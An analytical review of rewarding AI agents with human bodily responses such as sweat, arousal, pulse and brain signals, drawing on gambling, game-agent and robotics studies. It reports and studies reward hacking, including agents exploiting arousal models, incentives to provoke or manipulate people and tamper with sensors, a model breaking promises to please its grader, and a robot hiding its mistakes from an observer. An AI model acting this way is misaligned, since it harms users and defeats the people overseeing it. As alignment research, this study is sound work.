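Loot boxes are unusual in that the player can't lose on the outcome itself, because every box contains something. Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019), in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, studied people who had recently played the shooter *Overwatch* and opened loot boxes in it. The researchers showed them 49 videos of boxes opening, all recorded from one player's session. The game's items are labeled common, rare, epic or legendary, and every box contains at least one "rare"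 item, so the researchers sorted the boxes by their best item into 29 rare, 15 epic and 5 legendary boxes.

In an online experiment, 47 people rated each box. The average urge to open another box rose with rarity, from 25 (rare) to 33 (epic) to 44 (legendary) on a 100-point scale. Ratings of arousal and pleasure also rose. A second experiment repeated the ratings in a laboratory with 40 people wearing electrodes. The urge rose again, from 33 to 40 to 56, while disappointment fell from 76 to 53 to 18.

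The average sweat response was 0.58 for rare boxes, 0.54 for epic ones and 0.77 for legendary ones. The difference between rare and epic boxes was not significant, even though players enjoyed epic boxes more and wanted to continue more after opening them. Legendary boxes raised enjoyment, the desire to continue and sweating. Only five of the 49 boxes were legendary, though, so surprise may have contributed to the sweating along with the value of the contents.

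Skin conductance also began to climb before the result, while the box was still shaking. A designer could therefore use the wait to raise arousal, whatever the box contained. Larche and colleagues compare loot boxes to slot machines and argue that their results bear on whether governments should regulate loot boxes. But the participants watched recordings of someone else's boxes, and neither experiment measured whether they would pay for another. The urge they reported may well predict buying, but testing that would require real purchases.

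### Do near-misses keep people playing?

The Waterloo near-miss experiment could not show whether near-misses prolong gambling, because everyone played 240 spins. Dixon and colleagues relied for that claim on two earlier experiments, by Côté and colleagues in 2003 and by Kassinove and Schare in 2001. Pisklak and colleagues found problems with both.

The idea goes back to 1953, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that near-misses might encourage gambling by conditional reinforcement, the process by which a signal associated with a reward becomes rewarding in its own right. Skinner assumed that the signal only had to occur together with the reward. Pisklak and colleagues argue that later research gives more weight to whether the signal predicts the reward, and that a near-miss on a slot machine does not predict the outcome of the next spin.

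In Côté's experiment it did predict something. People played 48 spins for money, including 12 near-misses and nine wins. The wins then stopped without warning. One group went on seeing near-misses and the other did not, and the group that saw them played significantly longer. But Pisklak and colleagues noticed that in the first 48 spins a near-miss had come immediately before every win. The chance of winning on the spin after a near-miss was therefore

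P(win after a near-miss) = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%,

while the chance after any other result was zero. A player who picked up on this had a good reason to continue after a near-miss, which a real slot machine would not provide.

Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed the wins and near-misses and counted how many more spins people played. The 30% group then played an average of 10.3 spins, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group. The spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few people who played for much longer than the rest could have produced the difference. Measuring the effect of near-misses during a period without any is also odd.

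Other attempts gave mixed results. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one. In a study by MacLin and colleagues, people played longest on the machine with the most near-misses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hultman and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as evidence that near-misses prolong gambling. Sundali and colleagues analysed the records of 36 people who had played electronic roulette in a casino, and found no sign that near-misses increased how long they played or how many bets they placed.

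Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, starting with pigeons. A bird pecked a white circle, and three other circles lit up one after another. If all three were red, the bird got food. Red in the first two positions was a near-miss. Red in the last two was a "far miss", which had as many reds but showed the loss at the first light. After training, the researchers stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near-misses or far misses. Eight birds averaged 613 pecks with near-misses and 784 with far misses. In a version that marked losing positions in blue, the averages were 678 and 573. The differences went in opposite directions, and neither was significant.

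The version for people used the same circles. Each play cost 5 cents and a win paid 40 cents. People won a fifth of plays, for an average gain of 3 cents a play, until the 300th play, after which they could only lose. Of 296 students, 178 played long enough to reach the losing phase. Those who then saw extra near-misses did not play significantly longer than those who saw extra far misses. The evidence for no effect over an effect was weak, at about 2.4 to 1.

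Their last experiment complicates the earlier findings. Eight new pigeons learned that one coloured circle meant food and another meant none. They pecked almost exclusively at the food signal, although pecking it achieved nothing. When the food stopped, the researchers showed the food signal on either 80% or 20% of trials. The birds worked equally long in both cases, so the signal did not make them persist even though it plainly excited them.

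Pisklak and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor test of persistence. That undermines the positive findings of Côté and of Kassinove and Schare, but it undermines Pisklak and colleagues' null results just as much, because a test that fails to detect the effect of a real food signal could also fail to detect the effect of a near-miss. The students also had little at stake, and 40% of them left while they could still make money.

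The type of near-miss may also matter. Hultman's players were keener to continue after a reel stopped just short of a match than after an ordinary loss, but not after a reel slid past one. The average for both kinds of near-miss was 4.13 on the ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.11 for ordinary losses. Pisklak's experiment used circles that lit up in place instead of moving reels, so it could not test near-misses that stop just short, the kind that seems most likely to prolong play.

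Brain recordings have not settled the dispute. Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Near-Wins in Gambling*, reviewed 15 studies with 443 participants. Many measured the P300, a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after an event and is larger when the event is important or unexpected. It was consistently larger for wins than for losses. Three studies found a larger wave for near-misses than for losses, two found a smaller one and four found no difference. One study separated near-misses by position and found that, compared with a loss, the wave was larger when the reel stopped just short and smaller when it slid past. Dores and colleagues call for more research that makes this distinction, and criticise the field's small samples and inconsistent methods.

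Some of the reviewed studies also recorded what people did next. In a study of 19 people, participants tended to bet more often after a near-miss than after a win or a loss, though the figures overlapped. In a blackjack study, players became more cautious after near-misses. Near-misses may well influence the next decision in some games, but these results do not show that they generally make people gamble for longer.

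The casino industry is therefore more confident that near-misses keep people playing than the experiments justify. Near-misses could still have a modest effect, especially when reels stop just short, and real money or years of gambling might strengthen it. The sweat response to near-misses is much better established than any effect on persistence.

### Rewarding sweat and rewarding play

Laboratory play differs from casino play in ways that affect both measures. Most of these experiments used simulators, and participants gambled with money the researchers gave them. Play was also slow. The 2011 experiment left at least five seconds after each result for skin conductance to settle, longer than players wait at a fast casino machine.

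The evidence also comes from few places. The four Dixon experiments and the loot box study all come from Waterloo and share Mike Dixon as an author. The independent Swedish experiment did not reproduce the group's most striking result. Researchers excluded people whose sweat glands hardly responded, but a commercial product would have such people among its customers.

Even with these limits, the results suggest that two learning agents running the same game could learn different things if one were rewarded for sweat and the other for continued play. The first would learn to show the eye-catching stereo near-miss instead of the gramophone one. The second would have no reason to prefer the stereo near-miss unless it also kept people betting. Hultman's two kinds of near-miss produced almost the same amount of sweat, so the first agent would have little reason to prefer either, but an agent rewarded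 for players' wish to continue would learn to stop the reel just short of a match. Neither agent would necessarily learn what players like. A stop button, for example, might raise both sweat and the number of spins, although most players in the 2017 study preferred to play without one.

A reward for sweat can also favour pleasant events. In the Swedish game, wins produced the most sweat and were also what players liked best, with an average rating of 8.2 out of 10 compared with 1.6 for near-misses. An agent that could award wins in that game would have had a reason to give players what they wanted, at the casino's expense. In the 2011 game, near-misses produced about nine times the response of ordinary wins, so the same reward would have favoured near-misses over those wins. Which events the reward favours depends on the options available to the agent and how strongly people respond to each.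 Those responses could change if the agent used one option more often, because people would find it less surprising.

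## When a reward on the response favours provoking it

An agent's incentive to provoke a bodily response depends on the steps that lead from its actions to its reward.

### From action to reward

The agent takes an action, such as choosing the next event in a game. The action produces a stimulus, perhaps a noise or a puzzle. The stimulus changes what the person notices, expects and feels, and this sets off a bodily response. A sensor records the response, and a program converts the reading into a reward.

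Whether people approve on reflection depends on their state and on what they later learn about the system, but it affects the reward only if the designer asks for their judgment and adds the answer to the score.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for which variables an agent has reason to influence. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the agent's decision, and another is the utility, the quantity it should maximise. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal way of behaving, some decision d gives

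E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here E[U] is the utility the agent can ordinarily expect. E[U(X_d)] is the utility it could expect if X took the value that d would give it and d had no other effect.

Suppose a game shows a player a fair challenge, but the player sweats as if a loud noise had gone off. This changes the agent's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control sweating. If the player instead sweats normally but later regrets the session as much as if the noise had gone off, the reward stays the same, so the agent has no incentive to control whether the player endorses the session.

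Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Even with such a path, the incentive may be weak or absent, depending on the numbers, and they note that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

A physiological reward also depends on the sensor, which the agent could tamper with. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an activity-tracker example in which the agent has a direct incentive to control a person's physical activity, but has an incentive to control the tracker's firmware only to get better information. When the sensor's reading determines the reward, the agent has a direct incentive to control the sensor too.

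The definition leaves out side effects. For example, every optimal policy might make players regret the game, even though the agent gains nothing from their regret. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can produce such side effects. In a small simulation, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. Endorsement could fall in the same way in a game where the events that make people sweat most are the ones they like least.

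### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In each round of a game, the agent picks one of three events. "Response" is the size of the player's sweat response, and "endorsement" is negative if the player later wishes the event had not happened.

| Event | Response | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Fair challenge | 0.30 | +1 |
| Near-miss | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| Sudden loud noise | 0.90 | −2 |

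An agent rewarded only for the response learns to play the noise, and would do so even if players hated the noise ten times as much. But if the fair challenge produced a response of 0.95, the agent would learn from the same reward to give players what they wanted.

Players would get used to the noise. Suppose each immediate repeat cuts the response to an event by 30%, and a different event in between restores it in full. Four noises in a row then total 0.90 + 0.63 + 0.44 + 0.31, or about 2.28. Alternating the noise with near-misses gives 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 2.70. Habituation therefore favours an intermittent schedule over constant noise, but it does not make the agent return to the fair challenge.

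Over four rounds, the order noise, noise, near-miss, noise totals 2.88, slightly more than alternation, because a repeated noise still produces more sweat than a near-miss. An agent would arrive at this order without planning ahead, by picking the event with the largest response in each round. Over a long session, strict alternation is slightly better, averaging 0.675 a round against 0.66 for two noises per near-miss.

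The designer could add endorsement to the reward with a weight w:

reward = response + w × endorsement.

In a single round, the challenge earns 0.30 + w, the near-miss 0.45 − 0.5w and the noise 0.90 − 2w. The challenge earns more than the near-miss when w exceeds 0.1 and more than the noise when w exceeds 0.2, so it is the best choice above 0.2.

If repetition weakens the response but leaves endorsement unchanged, repeated play needs a larger weight w. At w = 0.25, four challenges give a total reward of 1.76, while two challenges followed by a noise and another challenge give 1.96. The noise causes some sweating itself and restores the response to the next challenge. Four challenges are best only when w exceeds about one third, so a designer who tested each event once might choose too small a weight.

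### When would an agent learn this?

To provoke the response, the agent must control something people react to and have enough freedom to cause strong reactions. An app that controls only the colour of a background may be unable to startle anyone.

The agent must also explore enough to find the provoking event. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could not become more common if none of the available actions displayed it, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward. Suppose the agent in the invented game starts with the fair challenge and picks an event at random 5% of the time, as the spider agent did. It will try the noise about once every 60 rounds. If only one event in 3,000 startled players, the agent would try that event about once every 60,000 rounds. A volume control could make the search much shorter, because the agent could keep making sounds a little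 louder as long as this raised the reward.

Training must then be strong enough for what the agent finds to change its behaviour. With imprecise sensors and few rounds, an agent might not learn that near-misses produce more sweat than challenges, although it would more easily notice the much larger response to the noise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize, but it describes its definitions as conservative and leaves open whether limited optimization of an imperfect proxy can be safe.

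To learn to change a person's sensitivity, an agent also needs some form of credit for later rounds. Suppose the invented game has a fourth event, a long silence, which produces no response but doubles the response to the next noise, to 1.80. An agent that counts only the current round never picks the silence. In a game of two rounds, an agent with discount factor γ gets 1.80γ from a silence followed by a noise, and 0.90 + 0.63γ from two noises. Starting with the silence gives more reward when γ exceeds about 0.77.

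### Incentives to change the audience

Setting γ to zero sometimes fails to stop an agent from working on people's sensitivity, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learning programs that can improve their scores by changing the people or data they deal with. An incentive to do this is present if the change would raise the score, and hidden if the program would not learn to make the change even with ample training. Switching to a different training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

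Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but takes one point off the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Like the silence in the invented game, cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it later. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agents should have defected. An agent failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

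Agents that learned by a standard method almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, where many agents learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. These agents often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. No agent received credit for later rounds, but the replacement step could select agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

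Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without such selection. In those runs the agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. They usually repeated their last move, so they mostly saw what happened when they cooperated after cooperating or defected after defecting. This made cooperation look better for the current round than it was.

A company could take the place of the replacement step by running several versions of a game for a month and keeping the one with the highest average response. This might select a version that had made players jumpier, even if the agent in each version optimised only for the current round.

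Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article on a topic increased readers' interest in that topic, and readers used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers scored recommenders on how accurately they predicted clicks, and ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. With it, accuracy improved faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of reader.

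The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it cannot show that real readers change in this way, only that the training method can affect how much a program changes its audience, even when the score stays the same. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, and it caused less at low accuracies. Moving programs between groups of users had worked as a remedy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well here.

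### Superstimuli

Evolution is another reason to expect trouble from strong responses. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds would sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. An exaggerated stimulus like this is called a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, applied the idea to consumer products. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything people ate while their sense of taste was evolving. Taste was a reliable sign of healthy food among the foods available then. Manufacturers looking for a stronger taste made products for which taste is a poor guide to health, and they had no equally powerful market incentive to make those products healthy.

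The same thing could happen with a physiological reward. Sweating might track enjoyment well enough during normal game events. But if other events make the player sweat more, an agent that seeks the strongest response has a reason to cause those instead. A designer who tested the sensor only on ordinary play would not know whether sweating still tracked enjoyment during these other events.

People have long searched for ways to provoke strong reactions. Hendlin (2018), in *I Am a Fake Loop*, argues that advertisers imitate the signs that trigger evolved instincts, and select for profit alone. Kerry (2022), in *The reward function is already how well you manipulate humans*, makes a similar point about novels and visual art, which spread when they capture attention and move people. Kerry raises the possibility that writers and advertisers may have already found most of what works, leaving little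 for a machine to add, but fears that AI could do much better. Kerry offers no measurements. An agent that takes a reading from each person's skin every second would at least have more detailed feedback than a novelist.

The argument applies better to products that people keep returning to than to provocation by startle. Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* defines superstimuli as inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral environment could, while harming people's survival or other high-level goals. That describes candy bars, and perhaps some video games, but few people want a sudden loud noise. A noise also doesn't have to be an invention to startle people, since thunder does too.

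Yudkowsky's evidence about games is also limited. He mentions at least three people who died after playing online for days without rest, and acknowledges that such deaths were exceptions. The candy bar example shows that a market can supply a pleasant signal without the benefit it once indicated, but it doesn't show how often this happens with other bodily responses.

### Does the agent have to want reward?

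Some alignment researchers object to thinking of trained agents as pursuing reward. In many methods, a reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to the action before it. An agent rewarded for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin might come to pursue tidy rooms rather than the reward.

The objection is sound, but an agent can learn to provoke responses without wanting reward. The agent in the invented game could be a table with three numbers, one for each event. When a noise produces a large response, training raises the number for the noise, and the agent plays it more often. Nothing in the table represents sweat or reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward internally.

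In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from experience. A commenter on the blog post *Physics of RL* imagines a powerful agent of this kind that is meant to improve someone's health and is rewarded based on "heart rate, sleep duration, and steps taken". The agent could take over its own reward signal and set it to infinity, it could force the person into endless exercise and inject them with drugs, or it could suggest helpful exercise routines, as intended. The agent pursues reward for its own sake only in the first case, but the second is just as bad for the user. The commenter adds that an agent without foresight could also arrive at the second outcome, by exploiting the measure slightly at random and then doing more of what was rewarded.

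The objection does weaken some predictions. If an agent has only learned to play a noise through a loudspeaker, we have no reason to expect it to start flashing lights when someone unplugs the speaker, or to tamper with the sensor unless tampering occurred and was rewarded during training.

Newer models may behave differently, because some do reason about what their graders reward. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks, and another copy on documents implying that it rewarded honesty. Then they gave the copies a task in which finishing meant breaking a promise. What the documents implied about the grader affected a late version much more than an earlier one. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when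 trained on the documents about finishing tasks, compared with 9% when trained on those about honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The experiment used written tasks, not bodily responses. But a model like this might work out from a description of a sweat sensor that loud noises would earn a high reward. It would then not have to discover this by chance, so the need for exploration would offer less protection.

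*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to suggest where this kind of reasoning is likely to appear. The model divides an agent's attempts into those that involve thinking about reward and those that don't. The agent gets better at both with practice, and some of what it learns in one environment carries over to others. With a single environment, thinking about reward becomes the main approach only if it is more effective from the start or improves faster. Training on more environments favours it, provided that it is more effective on average and that improvements in it carry over at least as well as improvements in the alternative. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, but by this reasoning a program trained on one game with one sensor is less likely to start thinking about its reward than a general-purpose model trained on many tasks.

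### When responses level off

Bodily responses have limits, and designers can impose limits of their own. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) describes a robot whose reward depends partly on the game and partly on the user's emotions. The game part is +1 when the user is losing and −1 when the user is winning, to keep up the challenge. For the emotional part, the robot counts skin conductance responses and converts the count x into an intensity score,

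1 − e^(−x),

which cannot exceed 1. The first response adds 0.63 to the intensity score, the second adds 0.23 and the third only 0.09. An agent rewarded for a high score of this kind would gain little by provoking a fourth response, but it would still have a strong incentive to provoke the first.

A limit therefore helps only if it is low enough. Suppose the designer of the invented game capped the response at 0.40. The near-miss and the noise would each earn 0.40 and still beat the fair challenge, which would earn 0.30. With a cap of 0.30, all three events would earn the same, so even a tiny weight on endorsement would make the challenge score highest. However, the reward would then no longer distinguish an exciting challenge from a dull one that reached the cap.

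Permanent habituation would weaken the incentive more than temporary habituation. If each use of an event permanently cut the response to it by 30%, the agent would play the noise four times and the near-miss twice before a fair challenge became the best choice. Real responses probably lie somewhere between full recovery and none. In the study by McPhetres and colleagues, goosebumps became less frequent over five showings of a video but did not disappear. Habituation makes endless escalation unlikely, but the first few provocations remain worthwhile, and the agent may be encouraged to vary them.

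### When people leave

A player who hates the noise can stop playing, and the agent then gets no more reward from that player's sweat. If the agent gets credit for later rounds, its reward also depends on whether the player stays, so it has an incentive to avoid events that drive people away.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers and ignoring habituation, that 2% of players quit after each fair challenge. The average player then stays for 50 rounds and produces a total response of 0.30 × 50 = 15. If 5% quit after each noise, the average player stays for 20 rounds and produces 0.90 × 20 = 18, so the agent still does better with the noise. If 10% quit, the total falls to 9 and the agent does better with the challenge. Because the noise produces three times the response per round, it gives the agent a higher total as long as it drives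 people away less than three times as fast. An agent that counts only the current round would ignore departures.

It also matters whether a company scores the total response or the average among active players, because the average can improve when weaker responders leave. Suppose five players respond to the noise at 1.20 and five at 0.60. Their average is 0.90 and their total is 9. If the five weaker responders leave, the average rises to 1.20 but the total falls to 6. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect in news, where inflammatory articles can drive moderate readers away and attract those with extreme views, which makes a recommender seem to perform better.

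One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of becoming addicted, and suggested that overly addictive games would lose sales if enough people did the same. That works only for people who foresee the problem and can avoid the product. Another commenter pointed out that supermarkets put candy bars beside the checkout, where customers have to wait.

Yudkowsky considered whether companies would hold back from making games more addictive once players began to lose their jobs and could no longer pay for a subscription. He thought competition would push companies to make them even more addictive, because a game that was 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. His figures are guesses, but the incentive is plausible.

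The risk that people will leave can thus keep an agent from using events that quickly put them off. It protects people much less from events they regret but keep coming back for, as some of Schüll's gamblers did. It also matters less when leaving is difficult. A patient partway through treatment, or an employee who has to use the company's software, may put up with noises that would make a paying player quit.

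## Agents trained on recorded or simulated human responses

An agent may need a million practice steps to learn a simple video game, more than most people would sit through while wearing finger electrodes. Researchers therefore often train agents on recordings of people, or on a response model that predicts what a person would have felt. This costs less and spares people discomfort. But the agent has nobody to provoke, so a rising score may only mean that it has found errors in the predictions.

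### High arousal scores with nobody playing

In *Affectively Framework*, Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play three video games for a reward based on human arousal. *Pirates* is a platform game in which the player runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies. *Heist* is a shooter with 25 enemies to eliminate, and *Solid Rally* is a three-lap car race. Each session lasts up to two minutes.

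The arousal model used more than 120 recorded sessions of each game, in which players had marked how their own arousal changed during play. These marks are the players' judgments rather than sensor readings. The researchers cut each session into 3-second windows and described every window by features such as the car's speed, the player's health and the current score. They then compared each window with the next, labelling the transition 1 if arousal rose and 0 if it fell, and discarding it if arousal stayed the same.

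Every 3 seconds, the program looked up the five recorded transitions most similar to what the agent had just done. It averaged their labels, giving closer matches more weight:

arousal score = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of recorded transition i, and the weight wᵢ is larger the more closely that transition resembles the agent's. If arousal rose in four of five equally close matches, the score is 0.8. The score therefore reflects how consistently arousal rose in similar situations, not how high it was.

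The researchers trained one agent on the arousal score alone, one on a reward for playing well, and one on an equal mix of the two. Each practised for a million steps in each game and then played 30 test runs. The table gives the average arousal score, with the game score in brackets as a share of the maximum.

| Player | *Pirates* | *Heist* | *Solid Rally* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.501 (0.476) | 0.496 (0.461) | 0.496 (0.795) |
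| Random actions | 0.578 (0.080) | 0.594 (0.027) | 0.397 (0.007) |
| Agent rewarded for play | 0.508 (0.278) | 0.518 (0.108) | 0.416 (0.413) |
| Agent with mixed reward | 0.827 (0.000) | 0.581 (0.045) | 0.385 (0.653) |
| Agent rewarded for arousal | 0.863 (0.000) | 0.850 (0.000) | 0.592 (0.000) |

The agents trained only on arousal beat the human average for arousal in all three games but never scored a point. They quickly found an area near the start where the model predicted rising arousal, and stayed there.

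The agent had learned to exploit the response model. It was playing the game itself with nobody watching, so no person was aroused. The prediction could hardly have been right for a human player either, because nobody's arousal keeps rising for two minutes while their character stands at the start of a level. In the recordings, arousal rose sharply at the beginning of *Pirates*. The model compared only two neighbouring windows at a time, so it could keep predicting a rise however long the agent stayed there. This is closer to sensor tampering than to provocation, since the predicted arousal rose without any actual response.

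Even random agents beat the human average in two of the games, because they got stuck early and produced the same arousal values over and over. The gain over random play is therefore better evidence of learning. It was between 0.20 and 0.29 in each game.

Adding an equally weighted reward for good play had opposite effects in different games. In *Pirates*, the mixed agent at first explored further into the level and reached a game score of 0.106 within its first 50 attempts, then went back to exploiting the start. In the racing game *Solid Rally*, the reward for driving dominated. The mixed agent drove better than the one rewarded only for play and had the lowest arousal score of all the agents. Testing the equal mix only on *Solid Rally* would therefore have missed the exploitation seen in *Pirates*.

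Barthet and colleagues describe arousal as a deceptive reward and expect an algorithm that explores more thoroughly to behave better. They also note that training was short and that receiving the reward only once every 3 seconds may have hindered the agents' learning.

### Go-Blend explores further

The same research group had already tried a more exploratory algorithm on the racing game. Go-Blend keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and tries new actions from there. In *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022), an agent using Go-Blend to maximise arousal did get away from the start. But it drove erratically, turning abruptly even when on a good course, and spent 60% of its time off the road. It averaged 3 points out of 16 and did not finish the first lap even in its best run.

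The researchers suspect that players had marked their own mistakes as highly arousing out of frustration, and that the agent was recreating those mistakes. The ratings fit this explanation, since players marked off-road moments as more arousing than ordinary driving, with a correlation of 0.38. However, the correlation was almost the same (0.39) for moments when the car was in the air on a loop, which players presumably enjoyed. Arousal ratings do not distinguish frustration from enjoyment. With better exploration, the agent had moved from one bad strategy to another, and the new one might well have aroused a real driver.

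Another Go-Blend agent received its reward for matching human arousal instead of maximising it. The target was the average arousal of 27 expert players at the same point in the race, and the reward depended on

similarity = (1 − |h − t|)²,

where h is the arousal that the recordings suggest for the agent's current situation and t is the experts' average, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Too much arousal cost as much as too little, so crashing on purpose did not pay. This agent averaged 11 points without any reward for winning, compared with 12.3 for an agent rewarded for points. It found high arousal mainly in the loop, where the researchers would have expected it.

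Matching human arousal works only if the people being matched are a good model. Barthet and colleagues report that imitating the arousal of weak players did not produce competent drivers. The target must also be hard to match by chance. *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) tested the original version of the algorithm on *Endless Runner*, a game in which the character runs automatically and the player switches lanes and strikes obstacles. An agent rewarded only for matching average human arousal scored 0.79 for the match, but random actions scored 0.75. The agent's game score was 0.25, compared with a human average of 0.70. When a quarter of the reward came from the game score, the agent scored 0.69 in the game and 0.76 for matching arousal.

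The racing study also tried using arousal without rewarding it. The agent was rewarded for points, but it returned more often to situations where its predicted arousal had resembled the experts'. It scored 13.3 points instead of 12.3, though with only three runs of each version, the gain may be due to chance. An agent of this kind has no incentive to raise anyone's arousal.

### An agent that builds the racetrack

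These agents all played games, but an agent would have to control the game to provoke a player. Barthet, Branco and colleagues built such an agent in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024). It designs tracks for *Solid Rally* from up to ten straights, curves, bridges and loops, and another program then closes the circuit. A computer-controlled car drives three laps while the arousal model, again based on similar moments in recorded play, predicts whether arousal would rise or fall.

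The designer earns more reward the more closely these predictions follow a chosen pattern. The researchers used three patterns: a constant rise, a constant fall, and an alternating pattern of rise, fall and rise. With a model based on all players, the predicted change went in the right direction 87.7% of the time for the constant rise, 81.6% for the constant fall and 74.7% for the alternating pattern. For random tracks, the figures were 72.4%, 66.4% and 57.1%.

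Tracks built for rising arousal averaged 5.1 loops and bridges, compared with 3.8 on tracks built for falling arousal. According to Barthet and colleagues, these pieces made the computer driver more likely to leave the road or crash, which can add to the predicted arousal. The designer's reward would be the same whether the arousal came from loops that a racing fan may want or from repeatedly going off the road.

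Results for separate groups of players give reason to doubt the model's predictions. One group of experts had become sharply aroused at the start of the recorded races and then less and less so. Yet for this group the model predicted rising arousal 89.8% of the time on random tracks and 97.4% on tracks designed for the group. The researchers point out that their computer driver was only about as good as a beginner, so it could not drive like an expert. Every recording also came from the same track, so the model had to extrapolate people's reactions to all the others.

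Nobody raced on the generated tracks, and the researchers call for a study with people. Systems that adapt live to a person can test whether that person actually responds, but they risk exposing the person to whatever the agent tries.

These four studies come from the same institute at the University of Malta and use the same collection of recorded play, so they do not confirm one another independently. The agent played badly in both studies that rewarded it for maximising predicted arousal. The results from *Solid Rally* and *Endless Runner* suggest that rewarding an agent for matching human arousal is safer than rewarding it for maximising arousal, provided that random play cannot match human arousal almost as well.

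### A car rewarded for calm

McDuff and Kapoor's self-driving agent, whose reward was higher when the predicted pulse response was calmer, had the opposite incentive. Its total reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × predicted calm,

where w is the share given to calm. The task was to keep up speed, to travel far from the starting point or to reach a goal, depending on the experiment. Every collision ended the run with a penalty of 10 points.

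With a mixed reward, the agent learned faster in all three tasks and became cautious about collisions sooner. Giving calm about three quarters of the weight in that reward worked well.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network was only estimating the distance to the wall. When they replaced its output with a score that depended only on that distance, the car learned more slowly and had shorter runs. They suggest that the network also picked up other dangers, such as turning at high speed. The agent learned mainly from the predicted pulse of the driver whose pulse the network predicted least accurately. They report similar results with the models for the other drivers, so the method seems to tolerate a fair amount of error.

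When calm made up too large a share of the reward, the car barely moved. This looks like the *Pirates* agent standing at the start, but the cause is different. A passenger in a nearly stationary car probably would be calm, so the prediction may have been correct, but the designers also wanted the car to travel.

McDuff and Kapoor also tried phasing out the pulse reward. Predicted calm made up the entire reward in the first run, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The car learned early not to crash, and its runs were longer than with the best fixed share. Phasing the reward out also gives an agent less time to find flaws in the response model, although they did not test this.

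### Robots trained on recorded brain signals

Engineers have also trained robots to avoid the brain's error signal. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. The brain recordings came from twelve people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study. A decoder estimated the probability p that a recording contained an error signal, and the arm received an extra reward of 1 − p.

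With the brain signal, the arm completed the task in 39% of attempts by the last third of training. When it was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, it never completed the task. With a detailed reward that engineers designed by hand, based on the ideal path, it succeeded in 54% of attempts. Results varied widely between runs, but the brain signal clearly helped more than the simple reward alone.

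In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, the same group trained the arm for longer and varied the weight on the brain signal. Without the signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. The rate rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm also had the fewest collisions. The researchers conclude that the heavier weight made the arm overly cautious, much like the car that would not drive. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The two experiments used different reward formulas, so a weight that is safe in one system may be harmful in another.

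Neither arm had much opportunity to provoke reactions. The twelve people's brain activity was recorded before training began, as they reacted to a different robot, so nothing the simulated arm did could change it. The follow-up fed these recordings through the decoder one after another, but it does not explain how it matched a recording to the simulated arm's movement. This makes it hard to tell how much the arm learned from people's actual judgments about mistakes.

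These robots received more reward when the error signal was absent, so a harmful shortcut would be to suppress the response rather than provoke it. With a live observer, though not with recordings, an arm might do this by making its mistakes where the person cannot see them, or by moving so monotonously that the person stops paying attention.

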